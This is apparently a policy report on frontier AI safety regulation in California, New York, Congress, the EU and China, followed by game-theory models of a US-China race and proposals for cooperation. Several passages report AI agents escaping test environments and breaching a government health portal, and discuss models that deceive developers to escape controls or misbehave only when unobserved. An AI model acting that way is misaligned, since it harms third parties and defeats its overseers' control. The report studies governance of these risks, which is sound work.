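California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest requirements apply to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish and follow a safety plan, called a framework. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* explains that the framework must cover areas such as cybersecurity, internal governance and incident response, and that developers must review it every year. Before releasing a new frontier model, a developer must also publish a report on the model's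 abilities, intended uses and limits. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger.

SB 53 requires a developer to write its own framework and lets the state penalise it for not following that framework, but it sets no minimum level of safety for models. This can put careful companies at a disadvantage, because a developer that promises to run twenty specific tests is much easier to catch in a violation than one that promises "appropriate testing". The maximum penalty of $1 million is also small for a large developer, since a model that earns $6 billion a year brings in that much about every hour and a half.

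New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee them. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeated violations, and developers' duties begin in January 2027. Illinois adds annual outside audits, which are an improvement because an auditor can compare a company's records with its framework, while California mostly depends on what the company reports.

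AEI calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a good argument for requiring disclosure first, since lawmakers can use what they learn to write better rules, but a weaker one for requiring nothing more. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects California's choices about how to implement SB 53 to affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. If so, a lax reading of the law would do harm well beyond the state.

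SB 53 also sets up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and others who need computing power for AI work. The plan is due by January 2027, and the cluster will depend on money from the state budget. CalCompute could help academics study AI safety without a developer's permission. But it gives frontier developers no reason to take more care, because they already have far more computing power than the state is likely to buy. Combining a duty for large companies with a benefit for other people may still be good policy and good politics.

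### Federal standards in exchange for preemption

Many AI companies would like Congress to replace state AI laws with a single federal one. Lawmakers can therefore offer developers preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, in return for accepting federal duties.

Earlier attempts to preempt state AI laws offered little in return to people worried about AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a budget bill of a ten-year ban on enforcing those laws. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a more serious bargain in the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page draft they released on 4 June 2026. Its central offer was a three-year preemption of state laws (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The preemption applied to laws on how companies develop AI, but not to laws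 on its use.

In return, large frontier developers would have had to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks, report incidents, undergo outside audits and refrain from punishing whistleblowers, according to a summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). They would also have had to hire independent verification organizations licensed by CAISI. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, puts the maximum penalty at $1 million a day. The legal research group LawAI notes that the draft would have given CAISI $100 million a year and moved it out of the standards agency that houses it.

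The value of preemption to a developer depends on what states would otherwise do. Suppose complying with each state's law costs a developer $2 million a year, and complying with a federal law would cost the same. Replacing three state laws would save the developer $4 million a year, and replacing fifty different ones would save $98 million. Since the three existing laws resemble each other, developers would gain mostly from preventing future laws, especially stricter ones, and the public would lose those laws.

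One safety group told Roll Call that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that some in the industry objected to what they called an "aggressive auditing regime".

In July the same representatives introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which was referred to committee on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). It would have stopped states from adding their own duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, but states could still have enforced general laws and laws protecting children. The sponsors' summary does not mention the three-year limit, so this version offered developers a longer-lasting benefit covering fewer state laws. Representative Scott Peters praised it as an alternative to a "fifty-state patchwork" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte,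 Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*).

Senate leaders discussed a tougher exchange in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the negotiators wanted to override state AI laws, but also to create a duty of care for developers and let the government block the release of unsafe models. Developers could challenge a block in court. The negotiators disagreed mainly about who should test the models.

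By December, the offer to override state laws had largely disappeared. Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act in November, and neither it nor its two main competitors would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill. The bill's supporters may no longer need a trade, or they may find that they can't pass a law without one.

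### Three bills in Congress

Each of the three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Bill | Main sponsors | Who tests the models | When the government can block one |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Trahan (Democrat) | Independent verification organizations | When it poses an imminent catastrophic risk, in the July version |
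| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Independent verification organizations | Before release, since every advanced model needs approval |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Before release if it is unacceptably dangerous, or in an emergency |

The FRONTIER Act requires the least of developers. Hashim and colleagues write that it has no binding federal safety standards. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office explains that, in the July version, the duties increase with a company's size. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years would have to publish a framework and pass an annual audit of whether it follows that framework. One with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion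 of AI spending would also have to hire a verification organization to judge whether its precautions are good enough.

"Good enough" means that an AI model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The principle is sensible, but it is very hard for an auditor to certify that a model meets it. The calculations based on Jones's model showed that people who agree on the risk can still disagree enormously about how much of it the benefits justify.

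If the verification organization finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who can suspend the model. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final one up to 90. To renew a final order, officials must make a new finding that the model is dangerous, even though nobody is using it by then. The developer can demand a hearing, where the government has to justify the order. These limits protect developers from a permanent ban based on a hasty judgement.

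Violating an order carries a fine of up to $10 million per violation per day. A developer whose model brings in $6 billion a year earns about $16 million a day from it, so the fine for a single violation might not be enough to deter the developer. The July version also makes wilful violations a crime, which probably deters executives more.

The definition of catastrophic risk is narrow. It covers certain incidents, such as cyberattacks and loss of control, that could cause at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the July bill, notes that the strongest powers apply only to risks at this level. Most of the hacking incidents of 2026 would probably fall below that level.

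The commentary also discusses the duty to report whenever a developer loses control of a model. This gives developers a reason to train models that don't try to escape, but they could instead end up with models that try to escape only when nobody is watching. Reports would fall in either case, so regulators need to inspect the training and testing as well as count the incidents.

The MONITOR Act would do most to change the developer's position before release, because a licensing system makes the developer show that a model should be released, while under the other approaches officials have to find a reason to stop it. Schiff introduced the bill on 3 December, according to a release republished by Targeted News Service. In September, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) had argued for independent monitors inside AI companies and a law requiring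 all companies to accept them.

The SAFE AI Act goes further by placing government evaluators inside companies to test models even before internal use. Testing this early matters because a model can do damage before it is sold. Government testers also avoid the conflict of interest that arises when developers pay their verifiers, but the government would have to recruit many experts whom the companies can pay much more.

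It also has an ambitious liability rule, which would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, much as the Rhode Island bill that Weil helped design would. The FRONTIER Act's fines, by contrast, go to the government and don't compensate victims.

The draft would let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require human oversight of AI research. Hashim and colleagues think this would allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. Such a limit would address the safety race directly, because it would also bind a developer's domestic rivals. But it would mean giving up some benefits of faster AI progress, and officials would have to measure capabilities well enough to enforce it.

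In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the sponsors present the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states. Its main weakness is timing. The power to issue emergency orders would begin almost immediately, but most other measures would start 18 months after the bill became law. By comparison, the July FRONTIER Act gave the regulator 180 days to write its main rules. Unfinished bills also lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to start again. Even if the SAFE AI Act became law in January 2027, most of it would not apply until July 2028.

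### Europe's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The strictest duties apply to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act does not specify how much testing is enough.

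The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A developer that signs the Code and follows it can use it to show that it complies with the EU AI Act. A developer that does not sign has the same legal duties but must show that its own methods are adequate, and the Commission has warned that non-signatories may face more requests for information. The Commission can also take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

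Signing the Code brings modest legal relief. A signatory gets a clearer way to comply with the Act, but the Commission can still find that it broke the law. Because signing only reduces legal work and uncertainty, the public gives up very little in return, but the benefit may not be enough to persuade a company that dislikes the Code's requirements.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the Code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. No major Chinese developer was among the first signatories. Meta refused, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Fourteen months later it signed the White House accord, which asks for less detail and has no penalties.

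For the first year, the Commission could not fine these developers. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand information, evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026). A 3 percent fine for a developer with $20 billion in annual turnover would be $600 million, which is large enough to be comparable to the profit from releasing a model early.

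The Commission has begun enforcement by questioning developers. By mid-October it had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, after both disclosed that agents had got out of test environments, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

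These cases may be hard to win. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a product goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that the exemption covers the tests in which the incidents happened. If they are right, the Act could allow a large fine for poor paperwork on a released model but none for letting an unreleased model break into a hospital's computers. Other laws, such as those against hacking, might still apply.

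### Registration and subsidies in China

China combines stricter control over AI services offered to the public with more generous state support. Its 2023 *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* require a company to complete a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China before offering the public a service that could influence opinion, such as a chatbot.

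Under a 2024 technical standard, a company prepares at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. It then tests the model on a sample of at least 1,000, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The company submits its results with the application, and regulators can run their own tests. By the end of March 2025, the regulator had registered 346 services.

This gives companies a stronger incentive than the White House accord does, because a company that fails can't legally launch its product. But most of the listed risks concern content, such as political criticism, discrimination and false information, so a chatbot could pass even if it can help someone attack a power grid. The 2023 rules also exempt systems that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public. Like the European rules, they therefore leave a gap for dangerous models that are still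 in the laboratory.

China's support for AI companies is separate from what it asks of them. In January 2025 it set up a national AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan, and cities such as Shenzhen offer vouchers that pay part of a company's computing costs. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 puts state support for AI research and computing infrastructure in the same article as better risk monitoring and safety supervision, but it does not make the support depend on a company's safety record. Cities could easily add such a condition to their vouchers, since companies already have to apply for them.

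China may soon regulate more of the development process. In November 2026, its economic planning agency promised to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (November 2026). That month, the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival. Earlier rules gave this danger little attention, and it is too early to know whether the new legislation will address it.

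### Have developers kept their word?

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden administration. The best evidence on whether they kept them is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which scored the companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, but the average was only about 50 percent. On protecting model weights, the numbers that an AI model learns in training, 11 companies scored zero. Some of them may have had good security that they kept secret, so the scores measure openness better than safety, though a promise is worth less to outsiders if they can't check it.

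Companies have also changed commitments that became inconvenient. ARI writes that developers have backslid over the past year and "allegedly reinterpreted" their own safety requirements. Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause is the clearest example of backsliding.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high cyber capability, Fortune reported. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only if a model could also act by itself for long periods, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous. The case illustrates why it is hard to enforce a plan that the company wrote, since OpenAI could resolve the ambiguity in its own favour by clarifying the framework.

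Incident reporting has a better record in some ways. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed embarrassing failures in 2026, including some that outsiders might never have traced to them. But disclosure can be slow. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare portal in June, and the government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026).

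SB 53 might not have required faster reporting to California. The law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, and a break-in to a government website usually causes neither. A model that deceives its developer to escape controls can also count, but only if it does so outside a test and greatly increases the risk of a catastrophe. The July FRONTIER Act would make loss of control reportable even if nobody was hurt. That rule is better because people can learn from near misses how to prevent a disaster without anyone being hurt first.

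### Voluntary commitments or binding duties?

Voluntary commitments can begin quickly. The White House took about two months to turn its accord into promises with dates, while most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect a year and a half after Congress passed it. Companies can also try methods that nobody yet knows how to write into law, and change them when they fail. If the auditors hired under the accord develop good ways to examine a model, Congress could require those methods later. Obernolte's office also argues that small developers should spend their time building new technology instead of dealing with federal red tape. That is a good reason to exempt small companies, but it hardly applies to the six that signed the accord.

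The case for binding duties is that the commitments matter most when a company would rather break them. On 16 September, ARI (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, urged Senate leaders to require enforceable standards and independent audits. They argue that voluntary transparency will "reach only as far as tech companies will allow". A binding duty also covers companies that would not volunteer, so a developer does not lose customers to a less careful domestic rival by keeping its promise.

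Binding duties can still fail if officials write bad standards. Anthropic's doubts about its own tests suggest that nobody can yet write a reliable pass mark for every dangerous ability. This objection is much weaker for reporting and audits. A government can require a company to disclose a break-in, give an auditor its records, and publish the auditor's findings, even if the government does not know which safety method works best.

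The accord already calls for most of what such a law would need. Congress could set a deadline for the same auditors and require them to report to the government as well as the board, and to publish a summary. It could let companies choose their technical methods, and offer faster reviews or quicker data centre permits to those with good results. The companies have said they will do the work anyway, so the extra cost should be small for any that intend to do it.

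## Why would rival states cooperate on AI safety?

A US law can stop American developers from cutting back on safety to compete with each other, but it doesn't bind developers in China. The two countries build the world's most advanced AI systems, and each sees them as critical to its rivalry with the other. They still have a reason to cooperate, because an accident or attack involving one country's AI can harm people in the other. How much they would cooperate depends largely on how their leaders weigh the danger of losing control of AI against the advantage of building the most powerful system first.

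### One race, two games

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that could each build superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly every kind of work. Each state either races or pauses for safety work. A pause only delays the technology, so one of the two states eventually builds it. Racing improves a state's chance of building it first, but a racing state that wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its AI, which harms both states.

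The payoffs below come from the model's formulas for two equally capable states. A safe win is worth 100 points and a safe loss is worth nothing. A state that races against a pausing rival wins about 82 percent of the time. The first number in each cell is State A's average payoff, and the second is State B's.

Suppose a loss of control takes 100 points from each state. If state A races alone, it gets 0.82 × (0.85 × 100 − 0.15 × 100), or about 57 points.

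| Prisoner's dilemma | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 50, 50 | 6, 57 |
| **A races** | 57, 6 | 28, 28 |

A gets more by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 28 points each, although each would have got 50 if both had paused. A promise to pause doesn't change this by itself, because each state gains by breaking it.

Now suppose losing control costs 400 points and everything else stays the same.

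| Stag hunt | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 50, 50 | −31, 20 |
| **A races** | 20, −31 | −18, −18 |

The stag hunt is named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together, though each could catch a hare alone. If A expects B to pause, A prefers to pause too, since racing would cut its payoff from 50 to 20. If A expects B to race, it races. The obstacle is now mistrust, but A does better by pausing as long as it sees at least a 30 percent chance that B will pause. If losing control meant losing only 200 points, A would need to be about 80 percent sure that B would pause.

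### Which game are they playing?

With these assumptions, the race is a prisoner's dilemma if the harm from losing control is less than about 160 points. Between 160 and 890 points, it is a stag hunt. Above 890 points, a state would pause even if its rival raced.

If the loser of a safe race received a share of the benefits worth more than about 23 points, instead of nothing, even the game in the first table would become a stag hunt.

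A large lead would make the leading country more willing to pause but the follower less willing, because racing is the follower's only real chance of winning. Suppose the leader would win nine in ten races in which both countries made the same choice. Both would then pause only if losing control meant losing about 370 points or more.

These thresholds are illustrative because the 15 percent risk is an estimate based on expert surveys, and the model assumes that both states agree on how bad losing control would be. Two of the researchers work for the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. But the model can still explain why people who accept the same logic reach opposite conclusions. Someone who thinks the fear that AI will kill everyone is a hoax sees little danger in racing. In September 2026, President Trump compared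 that fear to other supposed "hoaxes", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026).

Researchers disagree about which game is closer to reality. Abraham, Kavner and Moon choose the first in their RAND report, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), finds that adding shared risks to the game, such as misuse and loss of control, could create conditions for cooperation.

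*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that the race to superintelligence is a stag hunt, in which each state does best by cooperating as long as the other does too. People who want the United States to race usually assume that superintelligence would let its owner defeat any army. A rival that believed this would have reason to attack American data centres before the project was finished. Losing control of such a powerful AI would also be a catastrophe for the country that built it. Both dangers grow with the military advantage that superintelligence would give. The argument is therefore a good reply to anyone who expects total military dominance, but a weaker one to a government that expects a useful but limited advantage.

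A sensible government could end up racing. Suppose American leaders see a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if they build one, and a 20 percent chance that China builds one if they hold back. If they consider the two outcomes equally bad, they will race because it seems less risky. An agreement that cut the chance of China building one to 5 percent would reverse the decision, even though some chance of cheating remained.

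So American leaders' beliefs about China are crucial. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, write that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and that the United States should avoid provoking it into a race. Chinese companies' ambitions are less reassuring, though they are not the same as government policy. According to jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, Alibaba's chief executive announced a plan to reach superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion of investment, and the developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

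### What does each kind of cooperation give away?

Most proposals for cooperation don't require anyone to pause, so governments can pursue them without first deciding which game-theory model describes their rivalry. But they do have to consider what a rival could learn. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines four dangers of working together: it could make AI more powerful everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose national secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by planting a hidden way into a shared system.

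They apply these tests to four areas of work. The less challenging areas appear to be shared protocols, such as common safety procedures, and research on how to verify that parties to an agreement are keeping it. Shared infrastructure, such as computing clusters, and evaluations of AI models look harder. The table applies the same tests to five kinds of cooperation that governments might consider, starting with those that give away the least.

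| Kind of cooperation | What a state gives away | How it can limit the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Incident warnings | The fact that a system failed, and perhaps a weakness | Agree in advance which details to share |
| Safeguards against misuse by criminals and terrorists | Some knowledge of how it detects misuse | Share general methods and keep the exact filters secret |
| Test methods | Ways to bring out a model's dangerous abilities | Start with tests of reliability |
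| Safety research | Techniques that may also make models more powerful | Choose work that mainly improves safety |
| Limits on development | A possible military or economic advantage | Limit only the most dangerous projects, and inspect them |

Warning a rival about an AI incident gives away little and could be very useful. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company, China might take it for a deliberate attack. With an incident channel, a direct line for warning another government of serious AI incidents, American officials could explain what had happened and help stop the agent. Bucknall and colleagues suggest starting with a common definition of an AI incident, so that both sides know what to report. A warning can still reveal a flaw that the other side's hackers could use, so a government might first describe only the agent's behaviour, then disclose the flaw once engineers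 have fixed it.

Preventing misuse by criminals and terrorists is another promising subject for cooperation, because neither government wants them to have biological weapons. But both governments also run hacking operations, so they would find it easier to agree on keeping a dangerous model away from a criminal gang than on what their own intelligence services may do with it.

Test methods are more sensitive because the techniques testers use to get the best performance out of a model can also make it more capable. For example, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks. Testing whether a model could attack a country's infrastructure may also require detailed knowledge of that infrastructure. Tests for false or biased answers don't pose these risks.

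Safety research can have the same side effect, but scientists cooperate on it anyway. American and Chinese researchers work together more than researchers from any other two countries, and in 2017 China overtook the United Kingdom as Americans' largest foreign partner in AI safety research.

Bucknall and colleagues based their ranking on reasoned judgement, not measurement, and didn't compare the benefits. A protocol that records what everyone already knows is easy to share partly because it may change very little. Governments might therefore accept more risk to share a test that could reveal a catastrophic fault than to share another statement of best practice.

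### What did Cold War rivals share?

In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Helping an enemy lock up its weapons made Americans safer, because an unauthorised Soviet launch could have started a war that neither government wanted. Bucknall and colleagues add that the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about American weapons.

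A similar gift for AI would be a safeguard that works on anyone's model and reveals little about the model it came from, such as a procedure for cutting off an agent that has escaped. But many AI safeguards are part of how a developer trains its models, so they are harder to share without revealing other information.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 is a better precedent for incident warnings. American and Soviet warships had been harassing each other for years, and some had collided. The two governments agreed that their ships would keep clear of each other's formations, would not simulate attacks on each other, and would give notice of dangerous exercises. Naval officers met every year to discuss problems. The agreement put no limits on the size or weapons of either navy, so neither side had to give up any strength. Confrontations still occurred, and in 1988 Soviet ships deliberately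 bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, in waters that the Soviet Union claimed and the agreement didn't cover.

The United States and China could make similar rules for AI agents. They could promise to warn each other when an agent escapes, and not to test hacking agents on systems connected to each other's hospitals or power grids. However, investigators may need weeks to trace an AI agent, whereas a sailor can see which country a warship belongs to. A government could also claim that a deliberate attack was an accident.

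Rivals later cooperated in more intrusive ways. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites in the Joint Verification Experiment, which helped bring a treaty limiting such tests into force. The Open Skies Treaty let members fly over each other's territory, but only with approved sensors of a fixed resolution. In both cases, the governments agreed beforehand on exactly what the other side could see.

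### How much should the two governments attempt?

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) proposes "AI safety in parallel". Each country would make its own AI safer out of self-interest, whatever the other does, and binding agreements would be a bonus. The two countries' experts would share warnings of new threats and ways to test for dangerous abilities. American researchers have more experience with the safety of frontier models, while Chinese officials have more with registering and testing AI services.

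Sheehan would share a technique if it improves safety sufficiently more than it improves capability. If it made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, Americans would probably want even their adversaries to use it. This principle is sensible for clear cases, but nobody can measure safety precisely enough to apply it to close ones.

Sheehan doesn't expect the American and Chinese governments to trust each other. An American official can't just take a Chinese counterpart's word that they take a risk seriously, but can learn from a long technical conversation whether the Chinese side has worked on it. In a stag hunt, such evidence could make each state more willing to hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma it would not be enough, because a state would gain by racing even if it knew its rival was careful. Sheehan accepts that the approach may be insufficient.

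In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, information about rivals' capabilities can make a race more dangerous. Sheehan's exchanges would mostly concern precautions, which are safer to reveal, though test results can also reveal something about capabilities.

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, adopt the idea of parallel action but want a narrower agenda. Government experts would meet regularly to discuss the use of AI for hacking or weapons of mass destruction, and unreliable AI that could damage critical infrastructure. They would compare tests and safeguards without negotiating. The two sides might agree on red lines once they had rebuilt some trust.

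The analyst Paul Triolo wants the next phase of talks to produce a crisis mechanism with red lines on AI hacking, biological threats, military escalation and the theft of models. MacCarthy and Schonander think this is too much to expect. They are probably right that red lines would take time, since both governments would have to restrain their own agencies. But the governments could set up the crisis mechanism before they agree on red lines. The American and Soviet navies set up something similar in the middle of the Cold War, and the OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian government portal shows that the problem already exists.

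Others want binding limits. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, suggests agreements that would constrain AI development in China and, modestly, in the United States. Katzke and Futerman would limit a treaty to superintelligence, because civilian and military uses of ordinary AI are too hard to tell apart. The main argument for binding limits is that talking doesn't stop a race if both sides gain from racing. The main difficulty is letting inspectors see enough to confirm that a country is complying without exposing its military secrets.

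Opponents fear that such agreements would slow the United States down. Roussel and colleagues report that the American Enterprise Institute argued that an American moratorium would "delay innovation, empower bureaucracies, and hand an enormous advantage to China". In September 2026, Trump rejected any cooperation with China on AI, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

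In the prisoner's dilemma, a state that pauses alone gets only 6 points, which supports the warning against doing so. The fear of leaks is also reasonable where experts would share advanced tests or research. But neither argument is a good reason to refuse to share warnings about incidents. If an American AI agent is attacking a Chinese hospital, telling China about it gives away almost nothing, and staying silent could start a crisis.

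Chinese proposals give the United Nations a larger role. Tracking People's Daily's *Three of China's Leading Scholars Discuss the Future of Global AI Governance* reports that all three scholars favour a framework centred on the UN, though they are deeply sceptical that principles can be turned into effective governance. The UN would give poorer countries a say in rules that affect them. But most of those countries don't build frontier models, and negotiating among nearly 200 states would be a slow way to set up a system for two of them to warn each other. Those two could set up a direct channel first without ruling out a wider agreement.

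### Chips, distillation and suspicion

US controls on the sale of advanced AI chips to China are one of the main obstacles to cooperation. They are meant to preserve an American lead by leaving Chinese developers with less computing power. If they work, they make a mutual pause harder to agree on, because a country that is far behind has more to gain by racing. But if the United States lifted them, it would lose some of its lead and might become less willing to pause.

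Sheehan would keep chip controls out of safety talks, and would leave the talks if China only wanted to trade safety work for chips. MacCarthy and Schonander agree, and note that even McGuire, who wants tighter controls, thinks such controls are compatible with cooperation on safety. Keeping the two subjects separate makes sense for technical exchanges, because a government that does safety work only as a concession will probably do it badly. Separating them would be harder in a negotiation over limits on development, where each side gives something up and chips may be what China wants most.

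The controls now affect finished models too. An export order restricted Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, though the government later lifted the restrictions on Fable 5. Anthropic gave outside organisations a Mythos model to find flaws in their own software, but no Chinese institution took part, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. This may have kept a hacking tool from a rival, but it also left Chinese hospitals and banks less prepared for attacks by criminals with similar tools.

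A dispute over distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one) has added to the distrust. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (September 2026). In talks in July, Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026).

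Both sides have a point. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models. The dispute makes joint testing harder than sharing incident warnings or testing procedures. Joint tests could give Chinese researchers many outputs from an American model, which they might use for training, while sharing warnings or procedures gives them no outputs.

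Many in China suspect that Americans use AI safety to hold China back. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, writes that Beijing has dismissed some warnings about AI as "fearmongering" and sees calls to slow down as attempts to hold China back. *China's vision for global AI governance*, a commentary from Tsinghua University's CISS research centre, insists that AI governance must not become a tool of technological containment. The suspicion has some basis. McGuire, for example, would ask both countries to accept limits while the United States tightened chip controls on China. China would have less reason for suspicion if the United States proposed rules that also bound American developers and were useful to China from the start.

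The two governments also worry about different things. The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) says Beijing's more immediate fear is that people will use AI to tear society apart, and argues that China should work with other countries on the threats both sides recognise. This favours starting cooperation with misuse, though Chinese officials don't ignore loss of control. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that policymakers there have been preparing for some of the same risks that American researchers warn about.

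### What changed in November 2026?

The warning about human survival in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, came from *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"), an essay published on 16 November under the pen name Qing Yuan (青原, 2026). Qing Yuan argues that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that AI could develop goals people did not intend during an intelligence explosion, a period in which it rapidly improves itself. Qing Yuan also argues that no country could manage such dangers alone.

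According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. It suggests that at least some people close to the Chinese leadership think losing control of AI would be extremely harmful. That belief turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. But this is only one essay, it may express the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and it does not call for slowing AI down.

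The essay also argues for incident warnings on practical grounds. In 2026, flaws in widely used open models harmed companies in dozens of countries, and inconsistent rules for reporting them delayed the response. Qing Yuan wants countries to develop and share tools for tracing flaws and detecting fakes. American officials could accept much of this without agreeing with China about superintelligence.

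The essay gives a familiar explanation for distrust. It blames unnamed countries for repeatedly imposing export controls and forming exclusive clubs outside the UN, and says these actions have held back cooperation on military AI and joint risk assessments. It proposes starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and moving on to harder ones as trust grows.

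Officials who have worked together on flood warnings may find it easier to discuss an escaped AI agent. But flood warnings don't make frontier models safer, and trust may grow more slowly than the technology advances. An incident channel would be a better place to start, because it reveals almost as little as flood warnings do and addresses the danger that the essay presents as most alarming.

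## What has international cooperation on AI safety produced?

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up an incident channel and hold official talks on AI. By early December neither government appeared to have announced who would respond on the channel or what would count as an incident.

Since 2023, governments have held four AI summits, founded institutes that test models together, and commissioned a shared review of the evidence. These efforts have so far produced many statements and very few binding duties. Statements are easy for governments to make, so it is better to judge each effort by what governments or companies did differently afterwards.

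### From Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions, and the meeting produced no joint statement. In November 2024, President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

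*China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter article, credits the Geneva talks with producing this agreement. The timing is consistent with that, although the two leaders might have reached it anyway. The agreement changed little for the United States, which had made the same promise with Britain and France in 2022, but it was a bigger step for China, which had not joined that promise.

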